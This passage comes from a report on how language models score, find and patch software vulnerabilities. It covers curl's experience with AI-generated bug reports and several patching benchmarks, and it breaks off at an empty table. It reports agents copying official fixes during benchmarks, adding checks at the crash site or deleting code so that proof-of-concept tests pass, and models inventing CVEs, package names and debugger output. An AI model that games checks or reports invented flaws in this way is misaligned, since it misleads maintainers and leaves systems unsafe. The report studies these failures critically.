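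GPT-5's result is therefore not far below the level of agreement between these organisations and NIST. The comparison is rough, because three organisations are a small sample and the flaws they rated differ from those in the models' test. NIST's analysts could also consult more than the short description that the models received, which may have helped them agree with the organisations.

Some of the disagreements are large enough to change a patching schedule. Wordfence and NIST agreed that an attacker could use CVE-2019-25212 to read sensitive data. But Wordfence rated its effect on integrity and availability as "none", while NIST rated both as "high", so their scores were 4.9 and 7.2. For CVE-2024-24590, HiddenLayer rated the privileges an attacker needs as "low" and NIST rated them as "none", which gives scores of 8.0 and 8.8. The models also had difficulty distinguishing "low" from "none"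 when rating privileges.

People don't always repeat their own ratings either. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. That figure counts people who changed any rating, so the share of ratings that changed could be much lower. If each person repeated 20 ratings, for example, a 5.5% chance of changing each one would be enough to produce the 68%.

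Disagreement puts a ceiling on the score a model can achieve. Suppose that a metric has two options and that two scorers are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 82% of flaws:

Agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If one scorer's ratings serve as gold labels, a perfect model will score only 90%. A model that scores 79% must actually be right about 86% of the time, again assuming unrelated mistakes:

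Observed accuracy = 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 0.79

Errors in the labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because a model that has learned the scorers' habits from published records will repeat some of their mistakes and be marked correct. The CVSS study can't show which effect is larger, because each flaw had only one set of labels. Second scores for the same flaw will also become rarer now that NIST has stopped routinely adding its own.

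### Plans to automate the ratings

NIST announced in April 2026 that it was developing automated systems for the database, but in August it was still collecting ideas. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the database imports new CVE records automatically, usually within an hour, but still relies on analysts to add severity scores. NIST asked the public 30 questions about what to change and how to use AI, with answers due by 13 October.

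Faster scoring won't help if the records are false. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from a single online code repository, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. The entries still reached the national database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. A person or model that scores a flaw only from its description can apply the formula correctly even if the flaw doesn't exist, because finding out whether it exists requires examining the code.

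## Finding flaws in code: a laboratory test and the curl project

Language models can examine both code and descriptions of it. The hospital wrote part of its file-transfer software itself, so its staff might paste a function into a model and ask whether it is vulnerable.

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) built an automated test of this job, SecLLMHolmes, and described it in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. In October 2023 they ran it on eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of PaLM 2, the model that then powered Bard. The test has 228 pieces of code. The researchers wrote 48 by hand, took 30 from real software, and made the other 150 by altering existing examples.

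The handwritten programs cover eight common types of flaw at three levels of difficulty. Each vulnerable program is paired with a patched version to expose any model that calls everything vulnerable. The experiments test eight things: whether a model gives the same answer each time, how its randomness setting affects its answers, how much the prompt matters, whether its reasoning supports its verdict, which flaws it recognises, how well it handles harder code, whether harmless changes to the code cause errors, and how well it performs on real projects.

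### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

One of the handwritten programs prepares text for display on a web page by replacing special characters, so that `&` becomes `&amp;`. It accepts up to 31 characters and reserves 129 bytes of memory for the result, assuming that no replacement is longer than four characters. But the replacement for `&` has five. An attacker who enters 31 ampersands makes the program write 156 bytes, including one that marks the end of the text, and the last 27 overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

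A version of PaLM 2 tuned for code correctly classified this program as vulnerable on its first run, but wrongly reported that the program didn't check the length of the input. On the fifth run it classified the program as safe. A test that scored only verdicts would have marked the first reply correct, but a developer who followed its explanation would have added a second length check and left the flaw in place.

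SecLLMHolmes therefore scores the explanation too. For every piece of code, a security expert wrote a reference explanation of about 100 words. Three experts divided up the first 48, compared their work and agreed almost perfectly, and one of them wrote the other 180. GPT-4 then reads each model's reply, extracts a yes, a no or no answer, and summarises the reason. The framework compares that summary with the reference in three ways:

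- It measures how many word sequences the two texts share.
- It converts both texts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are.
- It asks GPT-4 whether the two explanations agree.

The explanation counts as correct if at least two of the three comparisons find a match. On 50 sample pairs, GPT-4's judgement was right 48 times and the word comparison 43 times. However, GPT-4 writes the summaries, makes one of the three comparisons and is one of the models under test, so the framework may be biased towards GPT-4's explanations.

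The models' verdicts usually matched their reasoning, but every model had exceptions. A PaLM 2 model identified that a program blocked semicolons but not the other characters an attacker could use to add a command, yet it classified the program as safe.

### Scores on the handwritten programs

The simplest prompt contained the code and a question about whether it had a particular type of flaw. With that prompt, the five best models got between 22 and 29 of the 48 programs right. Answering "vulnerable" every time would have given 24 correct answers.

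GPT-4 did much better with better prompts. It got 41 of the 48 programs right when the researchers told it to work through the code as a security expert would, and 43 (90%) when they also gave it solved examples. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from 17 prompts tried on the same programs. The solved examples also showed the same type of flaw as the program being tested, and the hospital's staff wouldn't know which type to choose.

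Most models did poorly on the patched programs. One program passed a username and password to a database library in a way that prevented SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. The safeguard depended on how two functions worked together. None of the models recognized it, and GPT-4 reported an injection flaw that wasn't there.

GPT-4's answers also varied when the researchers repeated a prompt ten times with the temperature at 0. It found the ampersand flaw in eight of ten runs when they called it a helpful assistant, and in two of ten when they called it a security expert.

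Real software was harder still. Ullah and colleagues chose 15 vulnerabilities published in 2023, after the models' training data ended, and cut the surrounding files from as many as 12,300 lines to fewer than 800. They concluded that the models failed this part of the test even with much less code to search.

### Renaming a function

To see what the models relied on, the researchers changed code in ways that don't affect whether it is vulnerable. Here is a simple example in the programming language C:

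```c
void save_name(char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
}
```

The function reserves 16 bytes for a name and copies the user's input into them. `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits, so a long name will overwrite other memory. The next version has the same flaw:

```c
void non_vulnerable(char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
}
```

Only the function's name has changed, which doesn't affect how the code runs. A model that calls the first version vulnerable and the second one safe has relied on the name instead of tracing the data through the code.

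Seven of the changes in SecLLMHolmes were trivial, such as extra spaces, random names or a function that does nothing. Six were deliberately misleading. In one, the researchers added `strcpy` to a program but used it safely. In another, they added a function that normally cleans up dangerous input, but placed it where it had no effect. Changing names or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4.

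These percentages are rough because each type of change was tested on only 9 or 12 programs. GPT-4 also sometimes changed its answer on unaltered code, so chance may explain part of its 17%.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, either. With the simplest prompt, the largest version of Meta's Code Llama kept all its correct answers through the seven trivial changes. But in the repeated runs with that prompt, it labelled both patched programs vulnerable every time. A harmless change is unlikely to alter the answers of a model that labels nearly everything vulnerable.

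### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which renaming, reordering or reformatting code made models worse at detecting vulnerabilities. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models lost accuracy on altered code, but UniXcoder, an older and much smaller model, lost only 0.1% on average.

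*SoK* (2025), a comparison of security problems in AI coding tools, tested models with misleading code changes like those in SecLLMHolmes. Renaming and fake clean-up functions misled every model. A model's accuracy on the original code was only weakly related to how well it withstood the changes, so the hospital couldn't use one to predict the other.

Agents have the same weakness. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in two coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers changed the code in a series of steps and checked after each one that a proof of concept still worked. Some changes had little effect alone but worked in combination. Confusing variable names still misled the models, but this trick is now easy to defeat because an analyst can first have the names replaced with meaningful ones.

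### From 48 programs to 176,000 lines

Half of the handwritten programs in SecLLMHolmes are vulnerable. The share is far smaller in working software, which makes false alarms a bigger problem, as it does with the SOC's alerts. curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has about 176,000 lines of code, according to *curl up 2026 summary* by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026). He estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The hospital's file-transfer software could easily contain it.

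If 80 of 6,000 pieces of curl's code contained a flaw, only 11% of the warnings from a model that is right 90% of the time would be correct. Anyone with a chatbot can produce such warnings, and many people have sent them to the curl project since 2023.

### Refuting one false report

curl began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019, through a website called HackerOne. The rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the start of 2024 the project had received 415 reports, as Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The team had confirmed 64 vulnerabilities, or 15%, and another 77 reports mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining 66% were neither.

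In the same post, Stenberg described two reports that he thought people had produced with AI. The first, which was easy to dismiss, came in autumn 2023, the day before curl announced a serious vulnerability. A user wrongly claimed that the details had already leaked. The report mixed up facts from older flaws, and the user said that Bard had helped find the problem.

The second report, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024), reached Stenberg on 28 December 2023. It concerned WebSocket, which keeps a two-way connection open between a program and a server. According to the user, curl copied text with `strcpy` without checking its length, so an attacker could send an oversized value and possibly run commands on the victim's computer. The report was in good English and included steps to reproduce the problem, a link to the line of code and a proposed fix.

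The code does use `strcpy`. But a copy of curl's source in Fuchsia, a Google operating system, shows what comes just before it:

```c
if(randlen >= sizeof(keyval))
  return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;
strcpy(keyval, randstr);
```

The first two lines stop the operation if the text is too long for the reserved space. The text also doesn't come from an attacker. curl generates 16 random bytes itself and encodes them as 24 characters, and the space holds 40 bytes. So the user's second step, supplying a value that exceeds the space, is impossible. Calling this code vulnerable is the same mistake that Ullah and colleagues tried to provoke by adding a safe use of `strcpy` to their programs.

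Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He asked the user where the overflow happened, received more invented details, asked again, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the user's replies but couldn't be sure. Even a correct report would not have earned a reward, because WebSocket support was still experimental.

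*AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list Stenberg keeps under his user name, bagder, contains 36 reports up to November 2025. One, from October 2025, repeats the already refuted claim about the same `strcpy` call. At least seven of the 36 concern `strcpy`, a function that security guides warn against but that is safe when the programmer has checked the length.

A report can also contain false evidence. In May 2025 a user submitted *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), with code for a malicious server and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, says that the function named in the output did not exist in curl and that the debugger session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

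### Confirmation rates fall to one in twenty

That month Stenberg announced that curl would immediately ban anyone who submitted what he called AI slop. In a statement quoted by Willison, he added that the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help.

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by early July only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. About two reports arrived each week. Each took three or four members of the seven-person security team between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At a 5% confirmation rate, the team must check 20 reports on average to find one vulnerability, which takes 30 to 240 hours. At the earlier rate of 15%, it would take about 10 to 80 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

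AI slop accounts for only part of this decline. Stenberg estimated that it made up about 20% of submissions, and removing all of it would have raised the share of reports that found real vulnerabilities only from 5% to about 6%. The true share of AI slop is uncertain, because he also described a growing number of bad reports that looked human but might have involved AI.

In January 2026 the team received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. In his weekly email of 16 January, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) counted 20 submissions since the start of the year and said the project planned to stop paying rewards. It stopped at the end of the month. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, whether or not AI had produced them. In his talk soon afterwards, he estimated that one report in 20 or 30 now described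 a real vulnerability, compared with one in six in the past.

### Valid reports made with AI

By then Stenberg no longer thought AI was useless for finding flaws. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. In his talk he praised tools that detected comments that contradicted the code beside them, or wrong assumptions in curl's code about another library.

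In his view, people caused most of the trouble by forwarding a chatbot's answer without checking it. Brockmeier says Stenberg had tried asking users to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public. People soon stopped admitting that they used AI, and banned users could open new accounts.

The people using the tools clearly affect the results. Stenberg reports in the collection of posts headed by *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Aisle, a company that combines AI analysis with human review, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual. Its staff have also contributed several dozen changes to the code. A careful researcher can discard a model's mistakes before anyone at curl sees them, so the confirmation rates of 5% and 15% measure the precision of the model and the person together, not the accuracy of any particular model.

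### Better reports in spring 2026

When curl stopped paying rewards, it also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move was a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne in March.

The reports changed after that. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. In an informal social media poll, developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Their replies show that the change was widespread, but not how large it was elsewhere.

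Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money. The models had also improved. curl made both changes to its reporting system within a few weeks of each other, so its figures can't separate the causes. But on 4 February Stenberg said early data suggested that ending the rewards might make little difference, and other projects saw better reports without following curl's timetable. Better tools therefore probably explain much of the improvement.

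### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was too good at finding security flaws for an immediate public release. Anthropic gave selected companies early access through Project Glasswing so they could fix serious flaws first. It also offered access to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports them. Stenberg accepted, but after weeks of delay he agreed to let someone else run the scan and send him the results.

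The report arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

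Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not much better than earlier tools and that the excitement about it had been "primarily marketing". But those tools had already found many of the easier flaws, leading to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the flaws left for Mythos were harder to find. Its five findings, of which one was correct, are also too few to estimate its precision well, since the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 62%.

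There is better evidence that the scan missed flaws. By late May the team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, which was due to include the one from Mythos, so other people and tools had found at least eleven more. The team may have fixed some of them before the scan, and many researchers searching for weeks had more chances than a single scan. Still, hospital staff who scan their own software once and receive a short list of flaws shouldn't assume the list is complete.

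On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a much more serious flaw in curl. The curl team rated it "high", and it was the first flaw, or one of very few, to get that rating since October 2023. If a user uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and might then run its own code on the user's computer. That would have required so many conditions to be met at once that a crash was much more likely. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, so the team could run it themselves.

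### Forty-five findings in one email

OSS Scanner regularly checks open-source projects that sign up for it. curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November the service sent an email listing 45 security vulnerabilities. The team's verdicts look very different from those on the reports it received before 2024:

| Verdict | Reports up to the start of 2024 (415) | OSS Scanner, November 2026 (45) |
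|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15% | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 19% | 80% |
| Neither | 66% | 9% |

The scanner did slightly worse than the earlier reporters when judged only by confirmed vulnerabilities. But it identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), while the earlier reporters did so in about a third of theirs. Its main weakness was judging whether a bug was a security risk. The team had also recently tightened its definition of a low-severity vulnerability, so it may have rejected some findings it would have accepted a few years earlier.

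One finding was worse than useless. The scanner had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

These exaggerated findings didn't come from careless people seeking a reward, so human behaviour can't fully explain why models call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that human reporters also have trouble telling the two apart. Many recent AI-assisted reports combine curl's options in ways that no real application would, which can reveal a genuine bug that puts nobody at risk.

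In autumn 2026, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had almost disappeared since spring. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent. They were far too long, but often included a working proof of concept, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

### Who pays for the checking

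SecLLMHolmes can measure how many flaws a model misses because the researchers know where all of them are. Curl's records can't show this, since nobody knows how many flaws remain in its code. They do show how many reports hold up when an expert examines them and how much work that examination creates, with a wrong report taking several people part of a day.

Correct reports also take time, because the team has to verify each claim, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish an explanation. By late May 2026 the team was receiving more than one report a day. If checking each one still took between 1.5 and 12 hours, 30 reports a month would require 45 to 360 hours, compared with 13 to 104 hours at the mid-2025 rate of two a week. A higher confirmation rate reduces the time wasted on false reports, but the total workload can rise.

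Most of this burden falls on the people who maintain the software. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week on curl before the increase, and in May he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He wanted companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, though he didn't expect many to do so. When he wrote about the bugs the scanner had found after the November email, eleven were still unfixed, and he was considering leaving the programme if its findings remained so minor.

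Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, and the hospital may have to wait several weeks after a flaw's details become public for a release that fixes it.

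## Writing fixes for known vulnerabilities

The hospital can wait for a curl release, but nobody else will repair the part of the file-transfer software that it wrote itself. Its staff might paste the vulnerable function into a model, describe the flaw and ask for a fix. The reply can fail them in three ways:

- The advice names a package, version or setting that doesn't exist.
- The patch doesn't stop the attack. It may change the wrong lines, or the program may no longer compile.
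- The patch stops the known attack but breaks another part of the program, or leaves the cause of the flaw in place.

The staff can rerun the proof of concept (PoC) to catch a patch that doesn't stop the attack. A patch that stops only the known attack will pass that check, so they could install it and believe the vulnerability was fixed.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and wastes a few minutes. But anyone can register an unused name, so attackers can ask a model common programming questions, collect the package names it invents and upload malware under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

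Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier put the same questions to 16 models from 2023 and 2024, and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. The one open model in the newer test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%.

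The best open models have therefore improved a great deal, but commercial models may not have improved. Churilov's first count included some correct code, because the name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the package's own name. By that count, which was closer to the older study's method, the five models averaged 5.6%.

Small models are still much worse, which matters if the hospital runs one on its own computers to keep its code private. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured a package hallucination rate of 39.2% for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger versions of the models it tested had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower. The wording of the request also matters. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested local coding models and found invented packages in up to 10% of replies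 to routine requests and 40% to 73% of replies to requests designed to provoke them.

Attackers don't seem to be exploiting most of these names yet. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All these figures come from general programming questions, so the rate for security fixes could differ.

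Models can also recommend real packages in versions with known flaws. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that, in one of its prompting modes, models specified a package version with a known CVE in anywhere from a third to more than half of the tasks. Checking that the package exists won't catch this, but free tools can compare a program's package versions with lists of known flaws.

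### Four checks on 112 old bugs

Testing a patch takes more work than looking up a name. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 security-related bugs that developers had already fixed in 84 open-source projects. They gave an agent the old, faulty code and a description of the bug, and put its patch through four checks:

1. Build: does the program still compile?
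2. PoC: does the input that used to trigger the flaw still do so? The researchers ran it ten times, because some flaws appear only occasionally.
3. Regression tests: does the program still pass the tests that the project had before the fix?
4. Developer's test: does it also pass the test that the project's own developers added when they fixed the bug?

They kept only bugs for which the developers had written such a test, and confirmed that the developers' own patch passed all four checks.

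In the first experiment, the agent used Claude Sonnet 4.0. In one run the prompt explained how to build and test the project, and in the other the agent had to work this out for itself. The pass rates, in percent, were:

| Language (bugs) | PoC, no instructions | PoC, with instructions | Developer's test, no instructions | Developer's test, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25) | 72.0 | 92.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 |
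| Go (62) | 72.6 | 69.4 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| Rust (25) | 80.0 | 84.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| All (112) | 74.1 | 77.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The regression tests hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones, since 97.3% of patches passed them in both runs. The developers' tests were much stricter. With instructions, 87 patches stopped the PoC, but only 49 passed the developers' tests.

Build instructions raised the PoC pass rate for C and C++ by 20 points. Le and colleagues explain that Go and Rust projects share standard build commands, while C and C++ projects each tend to have their own. An agent has to build a program to test its patch. This explanation is plausible, but 20 points is only five bugs, and each condition was run once. Even if no other results changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

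In a second experiment, the agent also received the PoC. For Go, where the PoC was a short, readable program, 16 more patches stopped the attack, but only four more passed the developer's test. For C and C++, where the PoC was usually a file of raw data, neither pass rate changed. Giving a model a readable PoC makes the hospital more likely to get a patch that defeats that PoC, but the patch won't necessarily be much better in other ways.

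### Two patches for PHP's range() function

One of the bugs shows how a patch can pass three checks and still be wrong. In PHP, a programming language that many websites use, the `range()` function lists the values between two endpoints, so `range(1, 4)` returns 1, 2, 3 and 4. Calling `range(9.9, [])`, where the second endpoint is an empty array instead of a number, crashed the program.

The cause was a shortcut for recognizing text. Inside PHP, each value carries a number for its type: 5 for a decimal, 6 for text and 7 for an array. When at least one endpoint had a type number of 6 or more, the function added the two numbers and compared the sum with twice the number for text:

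Treat the endpoints as numbers if: first type + second type < 2 × 6

With 9.9 and an empty array, the sum is 5 + 7 = 12, which is not less than 12, so the function treated both endpoints as text. Neither was, and the function crashed when it tried to read them.

The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the two types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch that also prevents the crash. It keeps the sum but, just before the function reads the text, raises an error if either endpoint isn't text.

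However, PHP is meant to accept a number together with a number written as text. In `range(9.9, '0')`, it should convert the `'0'` and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. The developer's test makes exactly this call:

| Check | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| Program builds | pass | pass |
| `range(9.9, [])` no longer crashes | pass | pass |
| Old regression tests | pass | pass |
| `range(9.9, '0')` returns the right list | pass | fail, raises an error |

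PHP receives whatever a visitor types into a web form as text, so a working website could easily make such a call. Installing the defensive patch would prevent the crash but might break one of the site's pages.

### What newer models improve

Le and colleagues ran all 112 bugs on three models from Anthropic, with build instructions but without the PoC:

| Model | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
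|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 patches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 patches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 patches |

Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose by 14, and the number that passed the developer's test rose by 19. Most of the second increase came with Opus 4.7. The paper concludes that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms but only marginally better at satisfying the developers' tests, and these figures don't support the second claim.

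About one in three of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the PoC failed the developer's test, so a benchmark that used only the PoC would make the problem look nearly solved.

### When a developer's test rejects a good patch

A patch that fails a developer's test isn't necessarily bad. Suppose an overlong file name can crash the hospital's server. One programmer might refuse such names with an error, and another might shorten them. Both designs could be secure, but the second would fail a test that expects the error. *P2Patch* (2026) notes that many evaluations of this kind treat the official fix as the target.

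The objection is weak for `range()`, because the defensive patch broke something PHP is supposed to do, but it may be stronger for other bugs. Le and colleagues accept that some developers' tests may be too narrow, and they don't report how many of the 33 rejected Opus 4.7 patches were secure alternatives. The true share of acceptable patches could be higher than 60.7%.

An evaluation can record a failure even when the fix is correct. In a trial on Fiber, a tool for building websites in Go, an agent fixed the bug and also improved an existing test. The developers had changed the same test, so the evaluation software couldn't insert their version and recorded a failure. Such conflicts could affect up to about 32% of cases in a run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' changes.

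Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, used a check that depends less on one developer's choices. For each of 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, they prepared a correct reference patch by hand. They then generated many harmless inputs and required the agent's version of the program to produce the same output as the reference version. The patch also had to withstand variations on the original PoC and pass the project's existing tests. Some of the results, in percent, were:

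| Agent and model | Stopped the original PoC | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 42.3 |

Ranking the models by proof-of-concept (PoC) results alone would have put GPT-5 far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini solved slightly more of the tasks. These tasks were harder than average because the researchers chose flaws whose cause was outside the functions named in the crash report.

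Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only the comparison of outputs. The researchers examined them by hand and found that none had fixed the vulnerability. This suggests that strict checks catch real defects and don't just enforce a preferred design, although the people who judged these patches had also designed the check. However, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed.

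### Patching the place where the program crashes

In half of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check, the agent had added a check to the code near the crash without fixing the underlying error.

Shen and colleagues describe a bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby is supposed to pack them into an array first. In one situation, the part of mruby that prepares the program miscounted and left 15 values unpacked. The part that runs the program then read an ordinary value as if it were an array and crashed.

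The developers corrected the count. The agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This defeated the PoC, but other functions that read values in the same way could still crash. If the first value was an array, it would pass the check, and the program would unpack the wrong data and continue without an error message. That would be much harder for the hospital's staff to notice than a crash.

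Other agents removed the code that crashed. In one task, an agent called Buttercup stopped an overflow in a network-monitoring program by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

### Two benchmarks from late 2025

The best success rates on two earlier benchmarks look almost the same. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 230 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a tool called SWE-Agent, did best, repairing 53 (23.0%). *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 CVEs in Python programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, repairing five (21.7%), while the average was about 7%.

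The match is partly a coincidence, because the tasks and the definition of success were different:

| | PATCHEVAL | VulnRepairEval |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | the vulnerable functions and details of the flaw | the vulnerable files, without being told where the flaw was |
| What counted as a repair | the PoC fails and the available unit tests pass | the PoC fails |
| Best result | 53 of 230 | 5 of 23 |
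| 95% interval | about 18% to 29% | about 10% to 42% |

VulnRepairEval would accept a patch that blocked the attack by disabling a feature. PATCHEVAL was designed to reject such patches, and eight patches from SWE-Agent and Gemini failed its unit tests despite stopping the PoC. But according to *ExploreRepair* (2026), only 176 of the 230 CVEs have both a PoC test and unit tests. For the other 54, a patch could break the program and still count as a repair.

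Many attempts in VulnRepairEval failed before a fix could be tested. DeepSeek V3 found no vulnerability in 87% of the cases, although every case had one. Other models wrote patches in a format that the software couldn't apply. A hospital employee would notice an unusable patch immediately, but might believe a reply that the code was safe.

In PATCHEVAL, the models and agents repaired on average 32.5% of the flaws that needed changes to between one and five lines, but only 7.7% of those that needed changes to more than 20. They repaired none of the seven that needed changes to more than two files. SWE-Agent also repaired fewer flaws, 32 instead of 53, when Wei and colleagues withheld the location.

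Telling Gemini why its patch had failed and letting it try again, up to ten times, helped more than anything else the researchers tried. Its repairs rose from 52 to 134 (58%). The researchers used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so some of these patches may have been fitted to the tests. The hospital would need a working PoC and good tests of its own software to use this method.

### Later scores and copied fixes

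Later models score much higher, though on different benchmarks. Shen and colleagues report that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, where a patch only has to stop one PoC. In stricter evaluations from 2026, Opus 4.7 scored around 60% on the developers' tests, as did GPT-5.6 Sol in PatchBench. The models have almost certainly improved, but these scores can't be compared directly with the 23.0% from PATCHEVAL, because the agents had more freedom to build and test their work, and the bugs and languages were different.

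Some of the high scores may come from copying. Shen and colleagues found that an average of 25% of the patches that agents wrote for SEC-bench were nearly identical to the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and had no tools. The researchers think that access to the whole project helps a model recall a fix from its training data. It is also possible that agents looked up the later fix, since Le and colleagues report that SEC-bench leaves each project's full history in place.

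Le and colleagues saw agents do this in their own trials. One agent with web access downloaded the official patch for a Go package called xz and followed it. Another searched a project's history, found an earlier fix for a related bug and copied its approach almost line for line.

Copying an official patch counts as cheating in a benchmark, but a hospital with a flaw in a public package should want the official fix. The hospital's own software has no official fix to copy, so results on unfamiliar code are a better guide to how well a model would repair it. PatchBench moved old flaws into newer versions of each program and rewrote the surrounding code, which reduced near-copies of the official patches almost to zero.

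*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 14 older models, which repaired real Java vulnerabilities more often than artificial variants of them. Memorization could explain this, but 23 of the 41 variants came from three vulnerabilities, so a few difficult cases may have lowered the repair rate for variants.

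### People patching with and without a model

In practice, a person usually decides whether to accept a model's patch. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure whether a chatbot helps that person. The study isn't finished yet, and the paper presents the plan and the results of a small pilot.

Eight PhD students each tried to repair four vulnerable Python programs, two with a chatbot and two without. Everyone could search the web. The researchers divided the students into two groups so that each program was attempted both with a chatbot and without one. The students had 20 minutes per program and could run the visible tests as often as they liked. After they submitted a patch, hidden tests attacked the program in ways the visible tests hadn't covered. The researchers called a patch a "fake fix" if it passed the visible tests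 of the program's functions but failed a security test.

| Result | With the chatbot (16 attempts) | Without it (16 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
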